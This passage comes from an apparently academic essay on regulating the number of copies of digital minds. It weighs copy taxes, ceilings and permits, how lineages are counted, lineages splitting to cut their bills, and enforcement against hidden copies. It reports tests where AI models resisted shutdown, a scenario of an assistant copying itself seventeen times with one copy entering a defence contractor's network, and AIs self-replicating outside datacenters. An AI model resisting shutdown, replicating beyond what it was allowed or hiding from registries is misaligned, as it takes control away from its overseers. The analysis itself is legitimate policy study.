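| Rising tax above 30 copies | −2,025 | −225 | 0 | 1,155 |
| Ceiling of 50 | −2,415 | −45 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 permits, 50 free to each lineage | −1,190 | +10 | +610 | 0 |

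The ceiling leaves A worse off than either tax does, and nobody receives any money. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation to AIs it restricts for public safety, perhaps paid after the danger has passed. They are thinking of early systems with dangerous goals, but a lineage that gave up 70 copies to protect other people's votes could make a similar claim.

Under the permit scheme, C does better than it would with no limit. The flat tax would have the same effect if the government divided the revenue equally among the three lineages. Whether a price on copying is fair to small lineages therefore depends largely on who gets the money.

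### What rich lineages can buy

Taxes and permits both let lineages that can pay have more copies than lineages that can't. In *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, Michael Sandel (2013) illustrates this kind of objection to inequality with an imaginary market in children, where less affluent parents might be unable to afford a child or might get only the children nobody else wanted. Sandel adds that severe inequality can make a sale less than voluntary, as when a desperately poor peasant sells a kidney. A lineage that sold its permits to pay for electricity would be in a similar position.

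In *A Critique of Negotiable Reproductive Rights as a Population Control Measure* (2026), Gadoury-Sansfaçon argues that tradable birth rights would reinforce economic and social injustice and introduce a eugenic element. With copies, the eugenic worry would be that prices determine which kinds of mind exist. After trading, A's kind makes up two-thirds of the population because its work sells for the most.

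According to de la Croix and Gosseries, Daly defends birth licences by arguing that the injustice comes from existing inequalities, and that giving everyone an equal share of a new asset doesn't make these worse. A Cato Institute review of Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* goes further, arguing that if poor people who didn't want to raise children sold the right to do so to rich people, money would flow from rich to poor.

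That depends on the price, as de la Croix and Gosseries showed with a simulation based on data from 158 countries. Without any scheme, the average was 1.38 children per adult. When they set a target of 1.2, licences were cheap and trading moved money from poor countries to rich ones. With a target of 1.0, licences were expensive and the money went the other way. They point out an awkward consequence for politics, which is that mild limits are the easiest to pass but the most likely to make trading favour the rich. (Poor countries still gained more than rich ones overall, because having fewer children saved their parents time.)

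In the three-lineage example, equal free permits address the complaint about money but not a complaint about power. C's share of all copies falls from 14% to 7%. If each copy has a vote, the scheme therefore makes inequality of power worse, and Daly's defence fails.

Boulding thought that if licences became very expensive, grants might have to help people who deserved children but couldn't afford them. He would also have used taxes to restrain the "less deserving". Applying this to digital minds would require officials to judge who deserved a copy. It would be safer to let every lineage make its first few copies free, as the rising tax does.

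People who object to rich lineages buying more copies have reason to prefer a ceiling, but a ceiling may not apply equally in practice. De la Croix and Gosseries note that China's one-child policy allowed two children in the countryside and one in cities. *Beyond the one-child policy* describes increasingly complicated exceptions, bribery, and local governments that came to depend on income from fines. If a fine is the only penalty for exceeding a ceiling, a rich lineage can pay it like a tax and make more copies.

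### Lineages that got there first

Hanson expects the first uploads to have an advantage over latecomers even without help from the law, because they will have more experience, lower costs and customers who already know their work. Giving out free permits in proportion to current size would add a legal advantage.

Suppose A, B and C receive each year's 150 permits in this way, and a fourth lineage, D, arrives. D's copies are worth as much as B's. With four lineages bidding, the permit price rises to 30 credits, and B and D each run 30 copies. B has 43 free permits, so it sells 13 of them for 390 credits, while D pays 900 for its 30. The two lineages do the same work, but B ends up 1,290 credits a year ahead because it was there first. Under a flat tax, they would pay the same.

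According to de la Croix and Gosseries, the name for this method, grandfathering, comes from voting laws in the American South in the late nineteenth century. Poll taxes and literacy tests kept most Black men from voting but also excluded some white men. Some states therefore exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers already had the vote.

Despite its history, grandfathering is arguably the equal division, because it gives every existing copy about 0.7 of a permit, whichever lineage it belongs to. Giving each lineage 50 permits would instead provide about 0.4 for each of A's 120 members and 1.7 for each of C's 30. In the world simulation, poor countries' gains were also about 50% larger under grandfathering than under equal rights per person. Hanson's large lineages of badly paid copies would resemble those countries more than they resemble A.

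Existing copies have a stronger argument because they were made when nobody needed a permit. But this supports giving each one a non-transferable permit for life, not giving its lineage an asset to sell. If the authorities issue transferable permits in proportion to each lineage's size, they can at least use a count from some year before anyone proposed the scheme, as pollution regulators commonly do, so that no lineage can rush to copy itself and claim a larger share.

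### Charging a copy for its own creation

A copy that owes 20 credits a year for existing could reasonably object that it never chose to exist. De la Croix and Gosseries similarly say that fines on parents who break the rules on birth licences must not affect the children, who aren't responsible for what their parents did. A yearly tax on the copy violates that principle. A 200-credit tax on the maker at creation seems to respect it, but the maker could lend the copy that amount at 10% interest. The copy would then pay the same 20 credits a year to its maker instead of the state.

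Defenders of the yearly tax can say that the copy is paying for its current use of public money and electricity, as a driver pays a congestion charge, and is not being punished for an old decision. But unlike a driver, who can leave the car at home, a copy can avoid the tax only by ceasing to exist, which is a strong reason to charge the maker instead.

As with a shared grant, a copy that remembers agreeing to be made has less reason to complain. In Hanson's example, the original keeps the job, the spouse and the paintings, while the copy starts without them. Before copying itself, a sensible mind would therefore choose terms it could accept as either the original or the copy.

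This works only if the mind takes the copy's position seriously. A mind that expects to keep the house may agree too easily to a life of debt for the copy. Bostrom and Shulman also think we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

Hanson also mentions making all the copies in a family responsible for what any one of them does. Where the penalty is a fine, he suggests that insurance could remove the copies' dependence on one another. Insurance could also keep a tax bill from ruining a copy. But members who had never wanted the family to grow would have to pay premiums too, so they would still bear some of the burden.

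### Selling the right to copy

The complaints so far concern who gets what. Sandel thinks markets can also be wrong when nobody is too poor to take part. In what he calls the corruption argument, he argues that putting a price on children would turn them into objects, fail to respect their dignity and weaken the norm that parents love their children unconditionally. Showing that trading helps the poor doesn't answer this argument, so de la Croix and Gosseries's results don't settle it.

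The same argument can apply to birth licences, even though nobody sells a child. A couple who buy a licence pay someone else to give up the chance of having a child. A fixed quota may be harsh, but it gives nobody a reason to put a price on that chance.

The philosopher Debra Satz replies to Sandel in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* that people can buy and sell a Bible without thinking its price measures its worth, and that paid carers can love the children they look after. Markets also let people trade when they disagree about what something means. She argues that even if selling a thing is a poor way to value it, that doesn't show that the law should forbid the sale. People may buy wedding toasts, for example, even if doing so seems tasteless.

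Boulding also defended selling licences on grounds of freedom, since he thought they would limit population with the least social control and leave the most room for individual choice. This defence seems fairly strong for copies, because a digital mind that sells a spare permit gives up the chance to create another adult like itself, and parental love may have little to do with that decision.

But Sandel also asks whether people should be allowed to sell their votes or their citizenship. If each copy has a vote, C comes close to selling votes when it sells 40 permits to A. Most people would object to that even if C got a good price. A government could avoid the problem by giving each lineage one vote, so that a permit granted only the right to run a copy.

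If the objection is to money itself, the law could let lineages give permits away but not sell them. Sandel describes a similar arrangement in which donors exchange kidneys without payment. If C could not sell its spare permits, it would have less reason to part with them, and some would probably go unused. A tax avoids a market in permits, though it still puts a price on making a copy.

### Whether humans would accept the same rule

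A law that restricts only digital minds might be prejudice. Shulman and Bostrom set out two principles for detecting it, both of which concern beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience:

- Substrate non-discrimination: if they differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status.
- Ontogeny non-discrimination: if they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

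Their practical test is whether we could endorse the same arrangement for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. The garden-debris reactor example applies this test to reproduction. They also warn that people once used arguments for special privilege to justify oppressing many human groups, so a rule that favours humans needs careful scrutiny.

The principles are weaker than their names suggest. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* observes that someone who believes only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the first principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. Equal status also doesn't require giving everyone the same things. In Bostrom and Shulman's example, a life-saving treatment should perhaps go to a younger patient rather than an older one, because the younger patient would benefit more. The same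 work compares basic income to disability benefits. Few people think it unfair that disabled citizens can claim money that others can't, so a state could pay humans more than digital minds if humans need more to live.

A flat tax that applied only to digital minds would have trouble passing the test. Even if a human child drew as much public money as a copy and did as much other harm, the state would charge a digital mind for its first copy and charge the human parents nothing. As with grants, the speed of digital copying wouldn't justify the difference for a mind that rarely copies itself.

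A rising tax does better, because the first 30 copies are untaxed and no human family would reach the taxable range by ordinary means. The law could apply it to anyone who makes more than 30 adult duplicates, whatever they are made of. The threshold also has to match the number of copies at which some harm begins, at least roughly, because a legislature could word the law neutrally and still pick a threshold simply because no human can reach it.

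Vote-sharing can be acceptable if humans who duplicated themselves would also have to share votes. Copies differ from identical twins, who each have a full vote that nobody wants to take away, because twins don't begin life with the same memories and nobody creates a twin to win an election.

Bostrom and Shulman's comparison with campaign finance limits on billionaires has some merit, because a spending limit applies to anyone rich enough to reach it. But the comparison supports some instruments better than others. A campaign limit restricts how billionaires can use their money in an election without stopping anyone from becoming a billionaire, so it is closer to sharing votes among copies than to capping the number of copies.

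Bostrom and Shulman also say that campaign finance laws, which rest on the assumption that people coordinate only weakly, may need revising. If each donor could give a candidate 10 credits, A's 120 copies could give 1,200 and C's 30 could give 300. Legislators would have to decide whether the limit applied to each copy or to the whole lineage.

### The complaints side by side

In the table below, "depends" marks verdicts that can change when one compares lineages instead of instances. In the invented example, A's members earn the most on average, so payments from A to C go from rich to poor by either comparison. If large lineages had badly paid members, as Hanson expects, the same payments would go from rich lineages to poor ones but from poor instances to richer ones. An equal endowment gives every lineage the same amount, which leaves the least for each member of the largest one. Under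 grandfathering, the largest lineages get the most permits because every existing copy counts equally.

| Complaint | Copy tax | Per-lineage ceiling | Copying permits | Lineage endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It burdens the poor | Depends, and also on who gets the revenue | Depends | Depends, and also on who gets the free permits | Depends |
| Rich lineages can have more copies | Yes | Not above the ceiling, unless a fine is the only penalty | Yes, but other lineages may be paid | Yes, as with no limit |
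| Early lineages keep an advantage | No | Only if the law exempts existing copies | Depends if permits follow present size; otherwise no | No |
| Copies bear the cost of a choice they didn't make | Yes if yearly; less if the maker pays | Yes, if earlier members have used up the places | Yes if copies must renew their own permits | Yes, through smaller shares |
| It sells what shouldn't be for sale | Sets a price, but creates no market | No | Yes, on Sandel's view | No |

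## Deciding what counts as a copy and which lineage it belongs to

In the three-lineage example, A has exactly 120 copies and nobody disputes which lineage each copy belongs to. Real officials would have to decide what counts as a copy and which lineage it belongs to before they could send out a tax bill or enforce a ceiling. Their decisions could change a bill greatly, and lineages would reorganize to suit whatever definition the law adopted.

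### One mind or ten million

The counting problem already exists for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Suppose a company runs one model on 100 machines that together handle 10,000 conversations, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in each. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the things that might count as a mind in such a case. The company runs one mind if the mind is the model, 100 if it is each machine running the model, and 10,000 if it is each "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation on whatever hardware. The paper also discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that the only plausible candidates for consciousness are physical implementations of the model and single forward passes. A forward pass is the computation that produces one token, so counting passes gives at least ten million minds. At 20 credits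 per mind, the company would owe 20, 2,000, 200,000 or at least 200 million credits, depending on what is counted.

Beckmann and Butlin think the three strongest candidates are the virtual instance and two options based on personas, the characters that a model adopts. Machines make a poor unit because one machine can handle many conversations at once, and a single conversation can move between machines in New York, Texas and California. They object to Birch's view on the grounds that each forward pass draws on information stored during earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction that follows 100 tokens uses 64,000 separate links to those tokens.

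Nobody has settled the matter for identical copies either. In 2006 Bostrom asked whether two brains in exactly the same state would have two experiences or share one, and what to say if only part of a brain were duplicated. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance as a separate subject, but allows that instances that share information might form a larger whole. The answer doesn't matter for some purposes, such as measuring electricity use, because two identical copies use twice as much as one even if they have only one experience between them.

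### What each measure rewards

The instance is a more natural unit for an emulated brain, or for an AI built to be one continuing individual. Officials could charge for every instance that exists, for the time each one spends running, or for the computation it uses. In the table, each method is set to charge 20 credits a year for an ordinary instance that runs all year.

| | Charge by instance | Charge by running time | Charge by computation |
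|---|---|---|---|
| Stored backup that never runs | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary instance that runs one day in ten | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary instance that runs all year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Instance that runs a thousand times faster, all year | 20 | 20 | 20,000 |
| One mind that uses as much computation as 50 ordinary ones | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |

If stored minds count as instances, a backup would face the same tax, quota or permit requirement as a running copy. Lineages would then keep fewer backups, and more minds would die in accidents. Backups are also hard to count, because one file can start any number of instances. It seems better to count a mind only after it has started running.

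Charging by running time works well for copies that exist only for an afternoon's work. It also lowers the charge for a lineage that runs its members in shifts, which is harmless unless paused members keep their votes.

Neither method charges extra for speed, so a lineage could cut its bill from 20,000 credits to 20 by replacing a thousand lawyers with one who thinks a thousand times faster. The switch would reduce the lineage's votes but not its demand for processors.

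It is harder to say how much public support the fast lawyer should get. It might live through what feels like a thousand years in a single year. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen doubts that felt duration matters in itself. He argues that we know of no account of subjective duration on which it plausibly affects how good or bad an experience is for someone. But his doubt is only about how long an experience feels, so a mind that fits a thousand years of projects into one year may still have more at stake than its neighbours.

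Large minds raise a similar difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom think some digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources. If one mind had as strong a claim as 50 ordinary ones, a lineage that merged 50 ordinary members into it would keep the same total claim but pay a fiftieth of a per-mind charge.

Charging by computation accounts for fast or large minds, and Shiller notes that measuring computation avoids the question of how many individuals there are. But the charge gives makers an incentive to build small, slow minds. If A could redesign its members to need a tenth of the computation, it could run ten times as many for the same bill, and each might have a vote.

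A government might instead weight each mind by how much of a mind it is, as Shiller does in some of his estimates. He scores a system from 1 to 3 on each of five traits, adds the scores, squares the total and divides by 225, so a system with full marks counts as 1. Under a tax weighted this way, a mind with a total score of 15 would owe 20 credits, one with 10 would owe 8.89, and one with 7 would owe 4.36. Shiller doesn't propose such a tax, and it would be a bad idea. Makers would save money by leaving out personality, stable goals or the ability to learn, which would hasten the future of drab and joyless minds that Bostrom fears.

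### Restored, edited and merged minds

Suppose an accident destroys a member of lineage A, and A restores it from last night's backup. If the restored mind counts as a new copy, A owes a creation tax for recovering a member it already had. The law could avoid this by treating the restored mind as the same instance, as long as the old one has stopped running.

Edited copies are harder, because officials must decide how much change makes a different mind. *When Should We Protect AI?* treats a system that has had a major update as a possible new subject that needs a fresh assessment. That is sensible for judging whether a system is conscious. But if the same rule decided lineage membership, A could give half its members a major update and claim a second allowance of 50 copies. If the limit instead covered all the copies a lineage ever makes, the rule could hurt A, because each update might count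 toward the limit.

Two minds might also merge. If both belong to A and the charge is per instance, A saves 20 credits, even if the merged mind uses as much computation as the two did. If one belongs to A and the other to C, officials could assign the merged mind to either lineage or to both. Suppose they assigned it to C, and C had 20 empty places under a ceiling of 50. With C's agreement, A could add a few of C's memories to 20 of its own members and move them into those places. Counting a merged mind in full against both lineages would prevent this, but a mind formed by an innocent merger would then also take up a place in each.

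### Why only a proportional charge is safe

Even if everyone agreed on how to count instances, a lineage could still gain by pretending to be several lineages. Let T(n) be the yearly charge on a lineage with n copies, and suppose that the average charge per copy, T(n)/n, rises with n. Now divide the lineage into two parts with a and b copies, so that a + b = n. Each part is smaller than the whole, so each pays a lower average charge:

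T(a)/a < T(n)/n and T(b)/b < T(n)/n.

Multiplying these by a and b and adding them gives

T(a) + T(b) < (a + b) × T(n)/n = T(n).

The two parts therefore pay less than the whole did. If the average charge instead falls with size, the parts pay more, and separate lineages can save money by merging.

To give nobody a reason to split or merge lineages, the charge T(n) on a lineage of n copies must satisfy T(a + b) = T(a) + T(b) for all a and b. Then T(2) = 2T(1), T(3) = T(2) + T(1) = 3T(1), and so on, so T(n) = n × T(1), which is a flat tax on each copy.

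A ceiling is an extreme case of a rising charge, with no charge up to the limit and a prohibitive one beyond it. With grants, by contrast, a lineage gains by splitting whenever the average grant per member falls as the lineage grows, as it does with a lineage endowment. Any instrument that bears more heavily on large lineages therefore rewards them for splitting, and changing the rates cannot fix this without defeating the instrument's purpose.

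Economists have found the same pattern in several other settings. In *Progressive and Merging-proof Taxation*, Ju and Moreno-Ternero (2009) study ways of dividing a fixed tax bill among people with different incomes. They show that, under two technical conditions, a progressive tax, which charges richer people at least as high a rate as poorer ones, never rewards people for merging their incomes. Using an earlier theorem, they also show that only a flat tax rewards neither merging nor splitting.

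Creditors of a bankrupt firm can play the same game. Suppose 120 credits remain to pay claims of 120 and 60.

| Rule | Larger creditor receives | After splitting its claim into two claims of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards (everyone gets the same, up to the size of their claim) | 60 | 80 |
| Equal losses (everyone loses the same, up to the size of their claim) | 90 | 80 |
| Proportional division | 80 | 80 |

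Claimants can gain by splitting their claims under equal awards and by merging them under equal losses, but they gain from neither under proportional division. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, credit the general result to Barry O'Neill. He proved in 1982 that, given a few other reasonable requirements, proportional division is the only rule under which merging or splitting claims never changes the total award. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) finds similarly that, within one family of rules, some prevent claimants from gaining by merging, others prevent them from gaining by splitting, and only one prevents both.

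Bitcoin is the closest setting to digital minds. It rewards people ("miners") for contributing computing power, and one miner can easily pose as many. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) considers a rule that pays in proportion to the square root of each miner's power. Two miners with 100 units each would get half the reward each, but if one of them split into four accounts of 25 units, that miner would get two-thirds. The paper proves that if miners don't mind risk, proportional rewards are the only ones that meet a short list of conditions, including resistance to splitting and pooling. If rewards come by lottery and miners dislike risk, no rule can resist both, but paying each miner a guaranteed proportional share does. A government that gave out copying permits by lottery would likewise encourage cautious lineages to pool their tickets.

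Proportional rules still reward people for lying about their size. Zumer and colleagues consider creditors who can inflate their claims at some cost. Under proportional division, creditors can be relied on to tell the truth only if proving an honest claim is free and each dollar of false claims costs at least a dollar to make. If a government gave out free permits in proportion to present size, A would gain nothing by splitting but would gain by inventing members.

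### Lineage A divides itself

Under the rising tax of n − 30 credits for each copy after the 30th, A stops at 75 copies as one lineage and pays 1,035 credits a year. If it registers as two equal lineages, each gets its own 30 free copies. When A has n copies in all, the next one is then taxed at about n/2 − 30 credits and is worth 120 − n, so A stops at 100 copies. The 25 extra copies are worth 800 credits a year and A's tax falls by 615 credits to 420, so splitting gains it 1,415 credits a year. Splitting also restores A's majority, since B and C have only 75 copies between them.

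| Instrument | A registered as one lineage | A registered as several |
|---|---|---|
| Rising tax above 30 copies | 75 copies, pays 1,035 | As two: 100 copies, pays 420 |
| Ceiling of 50 per lineage | 50 copies | As three: 120 copies, all it wants |
| Fixed grant of 1,800 per lineage | Receives 1,800 | As two: receives 3,600 |
| 150 free permits, divided equally among lineages | 50 free, pays 1,000 for 50 more | As two: 75 free, pays 500 for 25 more |
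| Flat tax of 20 | 100 copies, pays 2,000 | No change |
| 150 auctioned permits, no holding cap | 100 copies, pays 2,000 | No change |

The fixed grant fails worst, because if A registered each of its 120 copies as a lineage, it would collect 216,000 credits a year. The grant would then be a basic income of 1,800 credits per copy, which rewards copying far more than the per-head grant of 20 credits it was meant to replace. If lineages have one vote each, A needs only three registrations to outvote B and C.

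If auctioned permits have a holding cap of 74, A can register as two lineages and hold 100 permits again. But this raises the price from 7 credits to 20 and leaves A 637 credits a year worse off, so A would split only if it wanted the majority more than the money.

Officials can run a flat tax or an uncapped auction without knowing which lineage a copy belongs to. But because these policies ignore lineage, they do nothing to stop one lineage from dominating.

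### A corporation for each group of AIs

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) try to avoid deciding where one AI ends and another begins. They imagine a homeowner who asks an AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with AIs from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of these AIs has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which one.

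Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identity connects each action by an AI to a human who can be held responsible. Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. They illustrate the need for thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if both are content as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish them together.

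A lineage could resemble either pair of twins. Arbel and colleagues cite Palisade Research tests in which AI models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held the only copy of them. This suggests that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, though behaviour in a test is weak evidence of what a model cares about.

One proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. An AI that holds the A-corp's secret digital key can spend its money and sign contracts. It can also give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A public registry records the owner and lets a bank check that a permission is genuine. If the A-corp causes harm, it pays from its own assets.

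The AIs in charge therefore have a reason to share control only with AIs whose goals they trust. A-corps that choose badly lose their money, and with it the computing power their AIs need. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals. Officials wouldn't need to know how many AIs each A-corp contained.

That is an advantage for liability law but a serious limitation for controlling copies, because a ceiling or a copy tax depends on the number of copies inside each A-corp. A-corps also form around shared goals and money, whatever their members' ancestry, so members of A could run 50 of them, and a single A-corp could include members of A, B and C. A-corps would still give a tax office an entity to bill. Arbel and colleagues leave moral status out of their argument, but digital minds that had it might object to humans owning the only legal entities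 through which they could hold property.

In a footnote, they doubt that AIs would create A-corps without limit, because each one costs money to register and fund, and because dividing an organisation makes it harder to run. They point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This is plausible when a new corporation brings no special benefit. Under the rising tax, however, a second registration brings A 1,415 credits a year, which is worth 14,150 credits at an interest rate of 10%. A registration fee that high would stop A from splitting, but it would also shut out C, whose 30 copies are worth only 4,350 credits in total. The authorities could charge the fee only for second and later registrations, but then they would have to know which registrations were really A's.

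### The same copies under three laws

Technical facts alone can't settle how many participants a set of copies adds to an economy. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated an economy with 16 founding AI suppliers, an exact copy of each one's planning ability, and eight customers. The customers posted 64 prepaid route-planning tasks, which competed for four slots of computing power. Gurney and Morstatter ran the simulation under three sets of rules:

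- Each copy is an independent supplier that owns its abilities, takes on tasks and keeps the payment. This gives 40 participants: 16 founders, 16 copies and 8 customers.
- Each copy is extra capacity that the founder licenses out. A temporary worker with no account performs each task and then disappears, and the founder is paid. This gives 24 participants, plus 64 short-lived workers who don't count.
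- Each copy is a successor of its founder and inherits the founder's standing commitments but not its money. The whole lineage shares the duty to do a task, and whichever member does it is paid and frees the others. This gives 40 participants again.

The computers did the same work in all three runs, with the same routes and completion times. A tax of 20 credits on every copy with its own account would raise 320 credits under the first and third sets of rules and nothing under the licensing rules. An owner who wanted to avoid the tax would therefore call its copies licensed capacity. If the temporary workers had moral status, that label would hide 64 minds that someone had created and ended.

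The successor rules come closest to treating a lineage as a legal unit. But the simulation shows only that such rules are clear enough for a computer to run. Every task succeeded, so no lineage had to be held responsible for a member's failure. Gurney and Morstatter say their results have no bearing on incentives or efficiency, and they leave open how to treat merged or modified descendants.

### Descent or resemblance

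Officials could define a lineage by descent, using a record of every copying event. An edited copy would remain in its lineage however much it changed, so lineage A could not escape a ceiling by updating its members. Merged minds would have two parents, so the law would need a rule for assigning them to a lineage.

Tracing descent requires deciding where a lineage begins, though. Suppose a company trains one general model and adapts it into a thousand different characters. Starting the lineage with the general model might force a thousand very different minds to share one vote, but starting a lineage with each character would let the company create a new original by making a small adjustment. Someone could also train a new mind from scratch to imitate a member of A, and no record would show any copying.

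A test of similarity would catch the imitation. Officials could compare minds' weights or behaviour and put any two that were similar enough in the same lineage. But similarity doesn't divide minds into neat groups. Suppose the law groups minds that differ by no more than 10%, and A makes a chain of copies, each differing from the one before by a further 1%. The first copy belongs with the eleventh, and the eleventh with the twenty-first, but the first and the twenty-first differ by 20%, which is over the limit. If officials put the whole chain into one lineage, a long enough chain could connect minds with almost nothing in common. If they don't, A can edit its copies until they fall just outside the limit.

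Measures of similarity are also unreliable. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gave it a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated conversations. Limited retraining can therefore change a mind's character a great deal. Comparing behaviour can also mislead, because two AIs can act alike while pursuing different goals, as Arbel and colleagues warn. A similarity test would also penalise minds that merely happened to think alike, which would be like making two human strangers share a vote because they had the same opinions.

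Similarity is a better guide than descent to the risk that a single fault stops many minds at once, because two minds with the same flaw will fail together whether or not one is a copy of the other. Descent seems the better basis for votes and grants, where the complaint is that someone gained public money or power by making copies.

Assigning lineage by descent can be unfair to a mind that left its relatives long ago and has little in common with them. The law could let it start its own lineage after, say, 20 years of living and earning separately. A could use this exit to split, but the delay would make splitting much less attractive. A gain of 1,415 credits a year that starts in 20 years is worth about 2,100 credits today at 10% interest, compared with 14,150 if it starts at once.

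Similarity tests could help where records are missing. If a mind of unknown origin closely resembled the members of a lineage, officials could presume that it belonged to that lineage until someone showed otherwise. That would be hard on a mind whose maker had deleted the records, since it might have no way to prove where it came from.

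## Hidden copies, penalties and rival jurisdictions

The calculations so far assume that lineages report all their copies. A lineage could secretly run copies on a private computer to avoid the tax or exceed its quota. Hanson thinks covert copying might happen even under a world government, perhaps with cryptography to hide it.

### When hiding a copy pays

Suppose a lineage saves t credits a year by hiding a copy, officials have a chance q of finding it each year, and the fine is F. Hiding the copy pays if

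t > qF.

Under the flat tax of 20 credits, with a 5% chance of discovery, the fine has to be at least 400 credits to deter hiding. If it is only 200, a hidden copy costs its lineage an average of 10 credits a year in fines, half the tax on a declared copy. All three lineages then hide all their copies. A runs 110 copies, B 50 and C 20, and the state collects about 1,800 credits a year in fines instead of 3,000 in tax.

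A ceiling is harder to enforce than a tax. Hiding a copy from a tax of 20 credits a year gains a lineage at most 20 credits a year, but hiding a copy above a ceiling gains it the copy's full value. With a ceiling of 50, A's 51st copy is worth 69 credits a year, so the fine has to be at least 1,380 to deter it. With a fine of only 400, A would have about 100 copies, 50 legal and the rest hidden, which is as many as it has under the flat tax. With permits, the gain from hiding a copy is the permit price, so the fine has to double whenever the price does.

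Hanson makes a similar point about minimum wages in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* He argues that the further a law holds wages above their natural level, the more eagerly people in business will evade it with hidden copies of themselves, and he warns that stopping them might take draconian enforcement. A lawyer could keep one registered copy to meet clients and three hidden ones to draft contracts. If clients noticed that she did the work of four people, she could say that she runs four times as fast.

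Limits on copying also raise wages, because they make workers scarcer. Any limit that works therefore creates a reward for breaking it.

Hanson also expects most emulated workers to be copies that work for eight hours and then end, since they need only a third of the hardware per hour worked. Hidden copies of this kind would be hard to trace because those made the day before an inspection would no longer exist.

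### Copies with nothing to lose

Fines deter only those who can pay them. A copy with savings of 100 credits can't lose more than 100, so with a 5% chance of discovery each year, it expects to lose at most 5 credits a year, which is less than the 20 it saves by hiding. To deter it, officials would need at least a 20% chance of finding it each year. No fine will deter a copy that has no savings, however likely officials are to find it.

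Fining the lineage helps, but a lineage can run out of money too. Suppose A owns 10,000 credits and the fine is 1,380 per hidden copy. A loses everything if officials find eight hidden copies, so any more add nothing to its possible loss. If A puts 70 hidden copies on one site with a 5% chance of discovery, it gains 2,415 credits a year and expects to lose 500. Spreading them over 70 such sites would be worse for A, because officials would then have a 97% chance of finding at least one. To deter A from using a single site, officials would need about a one in four chance of finding it each year.

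A government could also fine whoever supplied the hardware. Officials can seize a data centre's buildings and processors, and its owner gets only the rent from a hidden copy, so a moderate fine might be enough to make the owner check who is renting. Such a fine would not help against a lineage that owns its own computers.

### Inspectors who forget

Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They want this oversight to protect digital minds as well as to count copies, because someone could imprison, abuse or kill a digital mind inside a computer without anyone outside noticing. They therefore think digital minds may need something like a child protection service. Hanson similarly fears that pirates who stole one copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into working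 as slaves.

Searches for hidden copies would severely invade privacy, because searching the computer that runs a digital mind could expose its thoughts, not just the letters and photographs found on a human's computer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending a digital inspector with full access, which would report whether a crime is taking place and then discard all memory of the visit. The inspector's source code could be public so everyone could check how it works.

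This would protect people fairly well against gossip and blackmail, but much less against a bad government. Police can search only a limited number of houses, whereas copies of a digital inspector could search every computer every day. A government that told the inspectors to look for unregistered copies could later tell them to look for dissidents. Publishing the inspectors' code would reveal the change only if citizens could also confirm that the inspectors were running that code.

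If hidden copies are rare, even a very accurate inspector would accuse many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 computers out of a million hold hidden copies, and the inspector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The inspector would flag 950 computers that hold copies and 9,990 that don't, so more than nine in ten accusations would be false. Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

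A government that cares only about votes and public money may not need these searches, because a hidden copy can't vote or draw a basic income without first appearing on a register. It would instead need to guard against false registration, such as lineage splitting. Searches matter more when the aim is to save electricity, protect wages or rescue mistreated minds.

### A register for every copy

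*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent proposal for tracking copies, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), designed for today's AI agents. Every agent would have an entry in a legal registry that ties it to a responsible person or company. If an agent made a copy or a helper, called a "replicant", the new agent would get its own entry under its maker's before it first acted.

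The company that deploys an agent would write the rules for its replication in advance, subject to any legal minimum. The rules would determine how many replicants the agent may make, for what purpose and on which machines, and whether those replicants may make more. Software would check each replication against these rules before allowing it. Withdrawing an agent's authority would also withdraw the authority of every replicant descended from it.

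AULA relies mainly on other people refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Banks, airlines and government offices would turn them away, and registered agents might have to report any they met. This makes hidden copies less valuable. Suppose A's 51st copy earns 84 credits a year and costs 15 to run, so A keeps the usual 69. If the copy can find only half as much work without registration, it earns 42 and A keeps 27. The fine needed to deter A then falls from 1,380 credits to 540.

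Blycha and colleagues admit that AULA can't stop someone from copying a model with publicly available weights onto hardware outside the system. They cite an October 2026 report from Anthropic, *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter*, which suggests that watching large data centres won't be enough either. They also warn that if agents multiply before registration begins, nobody can trace the copies made in the meantime, and the share of agents that a registry can govern keeps falling. They have not yet run the simulations that would measure how well AULA works.

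A tax office would find the family tree most useful, because a registry that records each new copy under its maker gives the size of every lineage. But AULA treats agents as legal objects and decommissions replicants when their task is complete. That is reasonable for software. If the replicants had moral status, however, decommissioning them would be killing them, and the registry would be a record of those killings.

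### What to do with an unlawful copy

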